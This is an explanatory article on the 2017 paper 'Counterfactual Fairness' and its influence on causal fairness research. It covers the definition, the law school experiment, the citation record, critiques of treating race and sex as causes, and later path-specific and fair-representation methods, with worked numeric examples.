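# The influence of "Counterfactual Fairness" (Kusner, Loftus, Russell and Silva, 2017) on causal fairness research

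## The 2017 definition and the law school experiment

A statistical model's prediction about a person is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group, such as another race or sex. Matt Kusner, Joshua Loftus, Chris Russell and Ricardo Silva proposed this criterion in *Counterfactual Fairness*, a paper for the 2017 meeting of NIPS, the machine learning conference now called NeurIPS.

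"Counterfactual Fairness" addressed the problem that machine learning models used by lenders, insurers and police forces learn from records shaped by past discrimination. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which a decision should not unfairly depend. Fairness through unawareness means leaving this attribute out of a model's inputs and doing nothing else. It fails when the remaining inputs carry the attribute's effects. Kusner and colleagues illustrate this with a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of a certain race also tend to drive red cars, but they are no more aggressive or accident-prone than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by car colour therefore charges members of that race more, even though it does not use race as an input.

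Another common criterion, demographic parity, requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group. An auditor can check it from the predictions and group labels alone, because it does not depend on why the groups differ. But two different social mechanisms can produce identical data, as Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*. A criterion based only on the data therefore cannot distinguish them, even when one mechanism is fair and the other is not. *Counterfactual Fairness* proposed writing down the mechanism and defining fairness in terms of it.

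### Structural causal models and Definition 5

"Counterfactual Fairness" states its definition using structural causal models, which came from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A structural causal model has a set V of observed variables, a set U of background variables that no observed variable causes, and a set F of equations, one for each observed variable. Each equation states how a variable depends on its direct causes and on background variables. In a diagram of the model, arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. A variable's descendants are all the variables it causes, directly or indirectly. To represent an intervention, the modeller replaces one variable's equation with a chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged.

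The same four researchers gave a plainer account in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018), where they suggest thinking of the background variables as describing a particular person at some point in time. If these variables stay fixed while the protected attribute changes, the equations yield the data the same person would have had in another group.

Let A be the protected attribute, X the person's other observed features, Y the outcome of interest and Ŷ the prediction. Write Ŷ with the subscript a for the prediction that results when an intervention sets A to a and the background variables U stay as they are. Definition 5 of the 2017 paper calls Ŷ counterfactually fair if, for any features x and group a,

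$$\Pr[\hat{Y}_{a}(U) = y \mid x, a] = \Pr[\hat{Y}_{a'}(U) = y \mid x, a]$$

for every y and every value a′ that A can take. The left side is the distribution of the prediction for a person with features x in group a. The right side is the distribution for that same person after an intervention has set the group to a′. What lies to the right of the bar is identical on both sides, so the comparison is never between two people who happen to share the same features. The definition speaks of distributions because x and a may not settle a person's background variables exactly. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) still states the criterion almost exactly as the 2017 paper did.

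Pearl's method for computing such a counterfactual has three steps, illustrated here with an invented example. Suppose an entrance test lowers the scores of one group's members by ten points, so that X = U − 10A, where X is the score, U is the applicant's preparation, and A is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. An applicant with A = 1 scores 60.

1. **Abduction** infers the background variable from what was observed: 60 = U − 10, so U = 70.
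2. **Action** sets A to 0.
3. **Prediction** recomputes the score with the same U: X = 70 − 0 = 70.

A college that admits everyone scoring 65 or more would reject this applicant in the actual world and admit the same applicant in the counterfactual one. Its rule is therefore unfair by Definition 5, even though it uses only X and not A. A rule based on U would give the same decision in both worlds, but the college does not observe U. It has to calculate U as X + 10A, so it needs to know the applicant's group to be fair. The same holds for the insurer. Kusner and colleagues note that, in a linear version of that example, an ordinary regression of accidents on both race and car colour amounts to a regression on aggressiveness and is counterfactually fair, but becomes unfair if race is dropped.

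Definition 5 does not require a model to be accurate. A model that outputs the same number for everybody satisfies it. The definition also recognises that discrimination may already have shaped the outcome Y. If prejudiced employers turn away qualified members of a group, who then default on loans more often, a perfect forecast of default is counterfactually unfair, because a person's group is one of the causes of default. Equality of opportunity, by contrast, compares how often a model gives a positive prediction to people in each group who truly have the positive outcome. If the recorded outcome is an arrest, and police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily than others, equality of opportunity treats the arrest record as the true outcome and does not correct for the uneven patrols.

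The definition does not determine which attributes to protect, so its users must choose them. Kusner and colleagues add that the causes of a protected attribute should normally be protected too. For example, if race is protected, the mother's race should be as well. The definition also assumes that race and sex can be causes, which some scholars dispute.

### From the definition to a working predictor

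Lemma 1 of the paper gives the simplest way to satisfy the definition, which is to make the predictor a function only of variables that are not descendants of A. No chain of equations leads from A to these variables, so changing A does not change their distribution or that of any function of them. Background variables always qualify because no observed variable causes them. A counterfactually fair predictor can still use a descendant of A if A's overall influence cancels out, as it does in X + 10A, but it generally does not cancel.

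An algorithm called FairLearning applies the lemma. The modeller supplies a causal model and training data. For each person in the data, the algorithm draws several samples of the background variables from their distribution given that person's features and group, and replaces the person's record with one copy per sample. It then trains a predictor, such as a logistic regression or a neural network, to match the recorded outcomes using only the sampled background variables and any observed non-descendants of A. For a new person, it infers the background variables from the person's features and group, and reports the average prediction over them. The person's group therefore helps to infer the background variables but is never a direct input to the predictor. The algorithm uses recorded outcomes only in training, because a new applicant's outcome is not yet known.

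How much the predictor can learn depends on how much the modeller is willing to assume. Kusner and colleagues distinguish three levels:

- **Level 1** uses only observed variables that are not descendants of A. The modeller needs to know roughly what causes what and nothing more, but in many problems few such variables exist, or none.
- **Level 2** posits hidden variables, such as a student's knowledge, that influence the observed ones with some randomness. Domain expertise has to justify them.
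- **Level 3** posits a fully deterministic model, for instance one in which each observed variable equals a function of its causes plus an error term. The modeller can then calculate each person's error terms exactly and feed them to the predictor.

Each level extracts more information from the data than the one before, at the price of assumptions that are harder to defend.

### Predicting first-year grades

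The main experiment used a survey by the Law School Admission Council (LSAC) of students who began law school in the United States in autumn 1991. According to LSAC (1998), the council collected the data in response to rumours that so few candidates of colour passed the bar examination that potential applicants doubted whether a legal education was worth the time and money. Kusner and colleagues used records of 21,790 students at 163 schools, which gave each student's race, sex, score on the law school entrance test (LSAT), earlier grade-point average (GPA) and first-year average grade. The task was to predict the first-year grade. They trained on 80 per cent of the records and tested on the rest.

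Kusner and colleagues believed that race and sex bias all three academic measures, which left Level 1 with no inputs. For Level 2, they posited a hidden variable, knowledge, that is independent of race and sex, and modeled GPA, LSAT score and first-year grade as effects of all three. They estimated each student's knowledge from the data and called the resulting predictor Fair K. For Level 3, they predicted GPA and LSAT score from race and sex alone, then used each student's residuals (the actual scores minus the predicted ones) to predict the first-year grade. They called this predictor Fair Add. The two baselines were Full, which uses every input, and Unaware, which omits race and sex. They measured error as root mean squared error (RMSE), where lower is better.

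| Predictor | What it predicts from | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Full | GPA, LSAT, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | GPA, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair K (Level 2) | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |
| Fair Add (Level 3) | Residuals of GPA and LSAT | 0.918 |

The fair predictors make errors about 5 to 6 per cent larger than those of Full, and Fair Add, which relies on stronger assumptions, does better than Fair K. Kusner and colleagues describe this as a small sacrifice of accuracy. However, even Full has a large error, and the paper reports no score for a model that predicts the same grade for every student, so a reader cannot tell how much Fair K improves on such a model, if at all. *Towards counterfactual fairness through auxiliary variables* (2024) includes this comparison, listing a constant predictor next to Full, Unaware and Fair K, which had by then become baselines themselves. A code repository called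 *Fair Machine Learning Using Causal Inference* reports a replication that supports the original figures, with errors of 0.873, 0.896, 0.936 and 0.918.

To test fairness, Kusner and colleagues assumed that their Level 2 model was true, because nobody can observe the grades a student would have earned if they had been another race. They fitted the model to the data and simulated students from it, once with their actual race and sex and once with these changed, then compared the distributions of predicted grades. The Full model's predictions shifted when they swapped black and white, Asian and white, or Mexican and white. The Unaware model's predictions also shifted, but less. Neither model's predictions changed much when they swapped the sexes, because the fitted Level 2 model contained only a very weak link from sex to GPA and LSAT score.

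These simulations show that the baselines are unfair if the Level 2 model is right, but they don't test whether it is, and Fair K passes any such test by construction. The paper acknowledges this by presenting the experiment as a study of how the method behaves on finite data when its assumptions hold. In the reviews that NIPS published (2017), one referee found the definition the most convincing of the paper's contributions, the algorithm less so and the experiments least, and asked for experiments on what happens when the assumptions fail. Another wondered whether the full algorithm was needed, since one could remove the effects of race and sex from the scores and summarise what remained. Fair Add comes close to doing that, and it had the lower error of the two fair predictors.

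Two years later, Kilbertus and colleagues, including Kusner and Silva, used the same data to test what happens when assumptions fail. They built a fair predictor assuming that the error terms of GPA and LSAT score are unrelated. Then they supposed that an unmeasured factor links the two error terms, and calculated how much the predictions would change if a student's race changed. Unfairness jumped as soon as they allowed a slight correlation, rose slowly over most of the range, and climbed again near the extreme. It stayed below the figures for the two baselines throughout. However, the comparison somewhat favors the fair predictor, because they scored the baselines by their distance from the fair predictor's outputs, not by how much the baselines' predictions change with race.

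### What the data cannot settle

Such checks vary one assumption and keep the rest, but Kusner and colleagues had warned that even experiments on every variable cannot, in general, show a set of structural equations to be false, because infinitely many sets fit the same observations. Loftus and colleagues give an example. Let U be a fair coin toss. The prediction equals A when U is 1 and the opposite of A when U is 0. Half of each group then receives a positive prediction, and this would remain true if an experimenter could assign A at random. Yet changing A reverses everyone's prediction. In a second model, the prediction is simply U, so changing A alters nobody's prediction. By Definition 5 the first predictor is as unfair as possible and the second is perfectly fair, but both models produce exactly the same data, so no experiment on A and the predictions could tell them apart.

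*Counterfactual Fairness* rejects a weaker criterion that compares only group averages under intervention. Experiments can in principle measure those averages, but an average can hide strong discrimination against half the people and in favour of the other half, as in the coin example. The paper instead advises treating a causal model as a conjecture, stated openly so that others can criticise it and revise it when new measurements arrive. The same four researchers offered a partial remedy at the same conference in *When Worlds Collide* (2017), which trains a single predictor to be approximately fair under several rival causal models at once. They accept approximate fairness because exact fairness under every plausible model would, in the limit, leave only predictors that give everyone the same answer.

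The original definition also counts every causal path from the protected attribute A to the prediction as unfair. Kusner and colleagues acknowledged that this is sometimes too strict, and that a path-specific version could allow the use of some descendants of A when the path through them is acceptable. They describe this idea in one sentence of the main text and leave the details to a supplement. Later researchers took up both the path-specific version and the warning about untestable equations.

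## Citations, surveys and use in the fairness research community

Researchers have cited "Counterfactual Fairness" often, but the figures depend heavily on the database. A Google Scholar listing from June 2026 shows about 3,300 citations for all of Loftus's publications, so the 2017 paper's own count must be lower. A 2025 profile on the website Rankless, *Joshua R. Loftus*, shows 161 "indexed citations" across ten papers. Rankless uses data from OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly publications.

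Part of the gap arises because Rankless counts a citation as indexed only if the citing paper has itself been cited. Its profiles of two co-authors give both filtered and unfiltered counts, with 2,300 of 8,500 citations indexed in Rankless' *Chris Russell* and 1,700 of 5,200 in Rankless' *Matt J. Kusner*, so the filter keeps roughly 27 to 33 per cent. At that rate, Loftus's 161 would correspond to 500 or 600 citations in all, still far below 3,300.

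The rest of the gap probably arises because "Counterfactual Fairness" is missing from the co-authors' profiles. Both profiles list *When Worlds Collide*, the companion paper from the same conference, with 53 indexed citations, but neither lists "Counterfactual Fairness" among the twenty works displayed. Some works on Kusner's profile have blank titles, but none has more than 57 indexed citations, which would be strangely low for the main paper. According to Rankless, OpenAlex records can be incomplete. If OpenAlex does not credit the paper to its authors, the 500 or 600 citations belong to Loftus's other work, which leaves up to about 2,700 of the 3,300 for "Counterfactual Fairness". The true number is probably lower, because Google Scholar tends to find more citations than OpenAlex and would raise the other papers' counts.

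Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Whose fairness?*, collected 692 publications on bias in AI and looked up their citations in OpenAlex. The median was 9 and the mean 93.5, because a few papers receive most of the citations. The most-cited paper has 5,913 and the fifteenth about 1,000. The 2012 paper in which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed that similar people should receive similar predictions is third, with 3,331. Google Scholar usually counts more citations than OpenAlex, so its estimate of 2,700 for "Counterfactual Fairness" is not directly comparable, but even half that number would place the paper far above the typical one in the field.

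A citation count does not show how citing authors used the definition. A paper adds one citation whether its authors train a predictor with FairLearning, argue that the definition is incoherent, or only name it in a list of fairness criteria. Shrestha and colleagues caution that citations may not reflect the uptake of methods or their use in practice. They also found that authors based in the United States led 58.3 per cent of the papers on general fairness, so a high count can reflect popularity within a fairly narrow community.

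### Priority and parallel proposals

Kusner and colleagues overstated the novelty of their work when they described it as "the first explicitly causal approach to address fairness". In *Causality* (2000), Pearl had already analysed sex discrimination in college admissions as a question about the direct effect of sex on the decision. In November 2016, four months before the first version of "Counterfactual Fairness" appeared online, Lu Zhang, Yongkai Wu and Xintao Wu posted a method that uses a causal graph to find and remove direct and indirect discrimination in data.

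An example in a textbook by Pearl and two co-authors comes even closer to Definition 5. It starts from a person's features, group and actual decision, and calculates the probability that the decision would have differed had the person belonged to another group. Kusner and colleagues object that this example conflates the prediction with the outcome. Their definition separates the two, so a modeller can train on a biased outcome without treating it as fair.

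None of the three referees of "Counterfactual Fairness" challenged its claim to be first, though one considered it more a "concept" paper than a technique. Russell's Exeter College staff profile, *Dr Chris Russell*, credits him with "one of the first causal approaches to algorithmic fairness", and this milder wording fits the record better.

Three other groups put forward causal proposals at about the same time. Niki Kilbertus and colleagues presented *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* at the same 2017 conference, and Kusner and colleagues acknowledged an independent causal proposal in their introduction. As Loftus and colleagues present it, the criterion of the Kilbertus group is

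$$P(\hat{Y} \mid do(A=a)) = P(\hat{Y} \mid do(A=a'))$$

where do(A = a) stands for an intervention that sets everyone's group to a. This is a group-level criterion, of the kind that the 2017 paper rejected as too weak.

In simple cases, this criterion leads to the same predictor as Definition 5. In the invented entrance test from earlier, the score is X = U − 10A. If the college predicts success with the formula bX + cA, substituting for X gives bU + (c − 10b)A. Intervening on A has no effect on this prediction if c = 10b, which reduces the formula to bU, a prediction from preparation alone. Loftus and colleagues make the general point that, if the equations truly describe the mechanism, cancelling A's total effect is an indirect way of predicting from the hidden variables. The two criteria give different results in cases like the coin-toss example.

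In *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, Razieh Nabi and Ilya Shpitser avoid structural equations. They first decide which effects of the protected attribute on the outcome ought to be zero. Where those effects are identifiable, meaning the data and the stated assumptions determine them uniquely, they express this judgement as a constraint on the observed data and fit a model that satisfies it. This requires fewer untestable assumptions than Definition 5, but Loftus and colleagues point out that many effects are not identifiable, that the method must discard information from any descendant of the protected attribute that lies on an unfair path, and that it is unclear how well the constrained model predicts the outcome compared with other fair models.

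The third proposal, by Junzhe Zhang and Elias Bareinboim, aims to explain an existing disparity, not to build a fair predictor. They split the association between group and outcome into parts due to the group's causal effects and a part due to common causes. They disagree with the 2017 definition about the last part. Suppose a factor influences both a person's group and the prediction, but the group has no effect on the prediction. Zhang and Bareinboim count the resulting disparity as "spurious" discrimination, while the 2017 definition counts the prediction as fair because the group does not cause it. Loftus and colleagues answer that anyone who finds such a prediction unfair should treat the common factor as a protected attribute too.

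Many groups have worked on causal fairness, so the field would very likely have grown without Kusner and colleagues, and its overall growth is not evidence of their influence. More specific signs of their influence are the comparison of an individual with the same individual in another group, the practice of training a predictor on estimated background variables, and the name "counterfactual fairness".

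### How surveys arrange the field

The same four researchers wrote the earliest survey to organise these proposals. Loftus and colleagues sorted causal definitions by whether they concern individuals or groups, whether they require explicit structural equations, and whether they aim to make new predictions or to explain existing decisions. Counterfactual fairness concerns individuals, uses explicit equations and aims at prediction. The survey described each alternative, including a path-specific variant by Silvia Chiappa, by how it differs from counterfactual fairness. Because the researchers who made the definition central to the survey had also proposed it, the survey is poor evidence that others had adopted it.

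Karima Makhlouf, Sami Zhioua and Catuscia Palamidessi had no part in the 2017 paper, so their *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) is better evidence of its influence. They ranked fairness definitions on Pearl's "ladder of causation", whose lowest rung covers questions that can be answered from observed data, the middle rung the effects of interventions, and the top rung counterfactuals. Definitions on higher rungs are harder to apply because they need stronger assumptions, and counterfactual fairness is on the top rung. Makhlouf and colleagues thus treated it as a standard definition in the field and one of the hardest to put into practice. Carey and Wu (2022), also independent of the original group, surveyed the many methods for measuring causal fairness that had appeared over the preceding years.

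*Causal Machine Learning: A Survey and Open Problems*, by Jean Kaddour and colleagues, is much broader and treats fairness as one of five branches of causal machine learning. It appeared in a journal in 2025, and Kusner and Silva are two of its five authors, according to Kusner's website, *Matt Kusner*. Kusner and Loftus had also argued for causal models to a general scientific readership in a 2020 comment in *Nature*. Two of the four surveys share authors with the original paper. The other two show that independent researchers considered the definition important enough to classify, though surveys of definitions are little evidence of whether lenders or courts use them.

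### Structural causal models at FAccT

The ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), called FAT* until 2020, brings computer scientists together with lawyers and social scientists. *Fairness Through Causal Awareness*, which David Madras and colleagues presented there in 2019, was an early paper at the conference to use structural causal models. It addresses data in which a protected attribute affects both the treatment people receive and the outcome that follows. Madras and colleagues used neural networks to estimate hidden variables from the data, then used the fitted model to choose fairer and more accurate treatment policies. Like the 2017 paper, theirs infers hidden variables, but it does so to choose treatments as well as to predict.

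At the 2021 meeting, Amir-Hossein Karimi, Bernhard Schölkopf and Isabel Valera applied structural causal models to algorithmic recourse, which means telling a rejected applicant what to change to be accepted. Advice that treats each feature separately can mislead, because changing one feature, such as income, changes others, such as savings. Karimi and colleagues therefore calculated the effects of an action with the same three steps of abduction, action and prediction, but they intervened on features the applicant can change rather than on race or sex.

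Some FAccT papers in the causal turn in fairness research have "counterfactual" in their titles, but their use of counterfactuals does not make them descendants of "Counterfactual Fairness". *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2020), by Amanda Coston and colleagues, is about treatments. One of its applications is child welfare, where call screeners decide whether to investigate a report of neglect. An investigation may prevent harm, so a model trained on recorded outcomes can learn to rate families who benefited from help as low-risk. Coston and colleagues instead predicted what would happen without the intervention and compared the model's errors in that prediction across groups. Their counterfactual changes what an agency does, rather than a person's protected attribute as in Definition 5 of "Counterfactual Fairness". In 2023 Luke Guerdan, Coston and others extended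 this work at FAccT to cases where the recorded outcome is also an imperfect measure of the one that matters.

FAccT also published two of the strongest criticisms of the idea that a model can counterfactually change a person's race or gender. Researchers at the conference therefore criticized the 2017 definition as well as using it.

### The dispute over race and gender as causes

A structural causal model represents race or gender as a single variable that a modeller can change while leaving the other equations alone. Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a legal scholar and sociologist, criticised this approach in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019). She argues that race is a social position, made up of relations and meanings that shape how people live and how others treat them, rather than a trait attached to an otherwise complete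 person. In her view, an analyst who changes only "race" and holds all of that fixed has removed most of what makes it race.

Lily Hu and Kohler-Hausmann turned this into an objection to causal diagrams in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (2020). They challenge modularity, the assumption that one mechanism in a model can change while the others stay the same. A well-known case discussed by Loftus and colleagues illustrates this. In autumn 1973, the University of California at Berkeley admitted about 44.3 per cent of the men who applied for graduate study and 34.6 per cent of the women. Individual departments admitted men and women at about the same rates, but more of the women applied to the most selective departments. A causal modeller draws an arrow from sex to choice of department and another from department to admission, and can then argue about whether this path is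 fair.

Applied to this case, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument implies that the first arrow is a mistake. In their view, being steered towards certain fields is part of what it means to be a woman in that society, not an effect of sex as a separate thing. If so, it is unclear what it would mean to change sex while leaving its social meaning untouched. They propose replacing diagrams of what a social group causes with diagrams of what makes up the group.

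Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Andrew Smart reached a related conclusion in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021), drawing on philosophical work about social categories and about when counterfactual statements are true. They argued that social categories often cannot be manipulated in the way a counterfactual requires. If so, there may be no fact about whether a lender would have approved a woman's loan had she been a man. They offered guidance for using counterfactuals more carefully and did not recommend abandoning them altogether.

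The 2017 paper came out before all three critiques and contains no theory of race or gender with which to answer them. A year later, Loftus and colleagues proposed a modest interpretation of the counterfactual as a comparison between two hypothetical individuals who have identical background variables but differ in A, which doesn't require anyone's race to change. They also list a person's *perceived* race among the factors outside that person's control. An experimenter can vary perceived race, for example by changing the name on a job application.

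This reading resolves the complaint that no one can intervene on race, but not the objection to modularity. The comparison works only if the background variables mean the same thing in both groups. In the entrance-test example, the two hypothetical applicants both have a preparation of 70. If differences in schooling are part of what makes someone a member of the group, it is no longer obvious which member of the other group counts as equally prepared.

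Loftus has since continued to work on causality and defended the approach on other grounds. Seven of the ten publications from 2021 to 2024 in the London School of Economics' list *Loftus, Joshua R* have "causal", "causality" or "counterfactual" in their titles. In the undated keynote abstract *Fair algorithms, causality, and measurement*, Loftus accepts that the models rest on strong assumptions and argues that these make a model interpretable, transparent and open to refutation. The Berkeley diagram partly supports this, since a critic can identify the exact arrow that seems wrong. But Hu and Kohler-Hausmann could agree that assumptions should be written down and still reject the arrow.

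Loftus (2023) responds more directly in *It's about time*, which takes up the debates over socially constructed traits and over whether something that nobody can manipulate can be a cause. Loftus proposes that modellers ask how far back in time a counterfactual reaches, which he calls its temporal depth. For a loan application, a shallow counterfactual changes the applicant's apparent race at the moment the lender reads the form and leaves income and work history as they are. A deep one supposes a different race from birth, so schooling, jobs and income may all have been different. Greater depth generally makes the fairness requirement stricter, because more of the applicant's record counts as a possible effect of race. This approach replaces the single question "what if this person's race had been different?" with several more precise ones. The shallow questions are much easier to defend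 against the critics than the deep ones, which come closest to the original definition's treatment of every path from A as unfair.

In a 2024 position paper, *The Causal Revolution Needs Scientific Pragmatism*, Loftus argues that the progress of causal methods has stalled because two groups resist them for opposite reasons. Some scientists accept only correct models, which rules out most causal models of society. Computer scientists prefer algorithms that need few assumptions and that they can automate. Loftus asks both groups to accept imperfect models that serve human purposes. Seven years after "Counterfactual Fairness", one of its authors thus thought that causal methods in general had fallen short of their promise.

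Later that year Loftus moved further from the 2017 definition. In *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, he, Lucius Bynum and Julia Stoyanovich granted that interventions on race may not fit the formal framework of interventional counterfactuals. They proposed backtracking counterfactuals instead. With this method, one keeps the protected attribute and the equations as they are, supposes a different result, and works out what different starting conditions would explain it.

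In the entrance test example, the rejected applicant had a preparation of 70 and scored five points below the required 65. A backtracking counterfactual keeps the applicant's group fixed and finds the preparation that would have earned this applicant a place, which is 75. For a rejected applicant from the other group, it is 65. This shows the ten-point disadvantage without requiring anyone to imagine a change of race. But the calculation still relies on an equation in which group membership lowers the score, so a critic who denies that race is a separable cause could object to that equation as well.

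## Methods for separating unfair causal paths and learning fair representations

In *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, Silvia Chiappa (2019) of DeepMind considers Definition 5 too strict for cases like Berkeley's, because it counts every effect of the protected attribute as unfair. She considers the effect of sex through choice of department fair as far as the college is concerned. But it would be unfair for the college to treat a man and a woman differently when they have the same qualifications and apply to the same department.

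Under Chiappa's definition, a decision about a person is fair if it would have been the same had the protected attribute been different along the unfair paths but kept its actual value along the fair ones. The modeller has to decide which paths are unfair and choose one group as the baseline.

### Correcting a record instead of discarding it

An invented example with the same causal structure as Chiappa's linear model shows how the method works. A college predicts a student's first-year mark Y from a teacher's rating M and the hours of optional coursework L. A is 1 for women and 0 for men, who are the baseline. The equations are

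$$M = U_M - 4A, \qquad L = U_L - 2A + 0.5M, \qquad Y = -3A + 0.5M + L$$

Teachers rate women 4 points too low, and examiners take off another 3. The college considers both effects unfair. Women also take 2 fewer hours of coursework, which the college accepts as a free choice. A higher rating encourages students of either sex to take more coursework.

The unfair effect is −7, the sum of −3 along the direct path, −4 × 0.5 = −2 through the rating, and −4 × 0.5 × 1 = −2 through the rating and then coursework. The fair path through coursework alone adds −2, for a total effect of −9.

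A woman with a rating of 40 and 43 hours of coursework has a predicted mark of −3 + 20 + 43 = 60. Abduction gives U_M = 44 and U_L = 25. Chiappa's method then sets A to 0 in the equations for M and Y but keeps it at 1 in the equation for L.

| Version of the record | M | L | Predicted mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 40 | 43 | 60 |
| A set to 0 on unfair paths | 44 | 45 | 67 |
| A set to 0 on every path | 44 | 47 | 69 |

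Her coursework rises from 43 to 45 hours to make up for the discouraging effect of the biased rating. The 2 hours she gave up by choice are not added back.

Correcting the record keeps information that other path-specific methods lose. Nabi and Shpitser's method averages over M and L when it makes a prediction. If the average student has U_M = 40 and U_L = 20, and the fitted model removes the two unfair links, every woman gets a prediction of 58, including this student, whose rating and coursework are above average.

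In their supplement, Kusner and colleagues had also accepted the effect through department choice, provided that the applicant controls the choice. Their "path-dependent" definition requires the prediction to stay the same when A changes and every feature that lies on no unfair path is held at its observed value. In the example, the path from rating to coursework to mark is unfair, so M and L both lie on an unfair path and neither is held at its observed value. The definition then reduces to the original one and doesn't allow the 2-point difference that the college considers fair. Chiappa's version can separate the fair and unfair parts of a single feature.

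### Chiappa's experiments

Real data rarely follow linear equations, so Chiappa used a variational autoencoder, a neural network that infers hidden variables from each record and can rebuild the record from them. If the model misses part of the protected attribute's effect, the hidden variables absorb it and the corrected record is still unfair. Chiappa therefore added a penalty for differences between the hidden variables of women and men. A stronger penalty removes more of the unfair influence, but also more useful information.

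The main test used the Adult dataset of 48,842 people to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Chiappa counted the direct effect of sex and all paths through marital status as unfair. The uncorrected model was 82.7 per cent accurate. With correction, accuracy fell from 81.2 per cent with no penalty to 73.4 per cent with the strongest penalty. Chiappa considered the model fair at about 78 per cent accuracy, because the hidden variables of women and men then had similar distributions. Chiappa based this judgement on comparing histograms, not on measuring how much individual decisions would change.

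Nabi and Shpitser's method was 73.8 per cent accurate when Chiappa set its fairness limit too loosely to have any effect, and 73.4 per cent accurate with a tight limit. Its low accuracy therefore came almost entirely from the averaging, not the fairness constraint. On the German Credit dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, Chiappa's method was 76.0 per cent accurate at every penalty strength, the same as the uncorrected model.

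An earlier preprint by Chiappa and Gillam (2018), also called *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, contains a test on the Berkeley data that the 2019 paper leaves out. They altered the records of 4,526 applicants to add direct discrimination against women. A model that used this discrimination predicted 71.6 per cent of decisions correctly, and one that used only department choice predicted 67.9 per cent. Their method scored 67.1 per cent, so it removed the unfair path with little other loss of accuracy.

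The preprint describes an accuracy of 74.0 per cent on the Adult data as no better than that of a dummy classifier, which ignores its inputs. By that standard, Chiappa's model with the strongest penalty and both versions of Nabi and Shpitser's were no better than the dummy. Chiappa's fair model, at 78 per cent, lost about half of the uncorrected model's advantage over the dummy. The preprint suggests that the loss of accuracy can be smaller. At one stage of training, accuracy was still 80.2 per cent when the measured difference between the sexes in the hidden variable for marital status had fallen by 99 per cent.

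### Fair representations

Chiappa's penalty resembles a technique the 2017 paper criticised for learning fair representations. A fair representation is a version of a person's data transformed to remove the unfair influence of the protected attribute, so that any predictor trained on it should be fair. The variational fair autoencoder, which Christos Louizos and colleagues proposed in 2015, infers hidden variables and penalises differences in their distributions between groups. Kusner and colleagues argued that such a penalty is neither necessary nor sufficient for counterfactual fairness, because the inferred background variables need no adjustment if the causal equations are right, and similar distributions do not correct the equations if they are wrong. For example, a representation could reverse the ranking of all the women and still have the same distribution for both sexes.

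Chiappa and Gillam answered with simulated data containing an effect that their linear model did not capture. Without a penalty, the inferred hidden variable differed between the groups. Both sides have a point, because a penalty can reduce the damage from a wrong model but can't guarantee fairness to individuals.

Later methods used counterfactuals more directly in learning representations. *Disentangled Representation with Causal Constraints for Counterfactual Fairness* (2022) extends Lemma 1 of the 2017 paper, which states that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it is a function of the non-descendants of the protected attribute A, to representations learned by an autoencoder. *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data* (2023) generates counterfactual versions of each record and penalises the distance between their representations and that of the original record.

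Zuo, Khalili and Zhang (2023), in *Counterfactually Fair Representation*, replace the penalty with a representation built to be fair. They compute the features a person would have in each group, average them, and give the predictor these averages together with the background variables. The student in the example has ratings of 40 and 44 in the two worlds and coursework of 43 and 47 hours, so her averages are 42 and 45. Her male counterpart has the same pairs in the opposite order and therefore the same averages. Zuo and colleagues prove that any predictor trained on this representation is counterfactually fair if the causal model is correct.

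They present the method as a way to use all the features, whereas the 2017 approach discards the descendants of A. With an exact causal model, however, the averages add no information, because anyone who knows the background variables can calculate them. In the example, 42 is U_M − 2 and 45 is U_L + 0.5U_M − 2. The averages can still help in practice, because a simple predictor may not find such combinations and the background variables that a neural network infers do not fully capture a record.

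Zuo and colleagues tested the method on the Adult and law school datasets, with sex as the protected attribute. They measured unfairness by the total effect, which is the average change in the prediction when a person's sex changes. The table gives their results for one of two causal models.

| Method | Adult: accuracy | Adult: total effect | Law school: squared error | Law school: total effect |
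|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 81.7% | 0.229 | 0.868 | 0.134 |
| Non-descendants only (2017) | 78.6% | 0 | 0.878 | 0 |
| Penalty on changed predictions | 79.1% | 0.082 | 0.870 | 0.099 |
| Zuo and colleagues | 79.3% | 0.016 | 0.869 | 0.108 |

On the Adult data, the method removed 93 per cent of the total effect and was slightly more accurate than the 2017 approach. On the law school data, it removed only a fifth, despite the proof of perfect fairness. With the other causal model it removed about half. The shortfall is probably because the proof assumes exact equations, while the experiments used neural networks that only approximate them. The law school test was easy in some respects, since it treated race as an ordinary input and the 2017 experiment had found only a very weak link between sex and the test scores.

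Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, average the predictions instead of the features. They assume that A is independent of the background variables and that a person's features and group determine those variables exactly. Let φ be the most accurate predictor without any fairness constraint, and x′ the features that the person would have had in the other group a′. The most accurate counterfactually fair prediction is then

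$$P(A=a)\,\phi(x,a) + P(A=a')\,\phi(x',a')$$

If half the students are women, the student in the example gets (60 + 69)/2 = 64.5, and so does her male counterpart. Setting A to 0 on every path would give both 69, which is equally fair by Definition 5 but fits the recorded marks less well.

Zhou and colleagues also calculate the smallest increase in prediction error that perfect counterfactual fairness requires. For squared error, it is the variance of A multiplied by the average squared gap between the two predictions. In the example, this is 0.25 × 9² = 20.25, because everyone's prediction moves by 4.5 points. For classification, the increase is the amount of information that a person's group still gives about the outcome once the background variables are known. Both calculations use recorded outcomes, however, so if examiners marked women down unfairly, part of the added error is the correction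 proposed in the 2017 paper.

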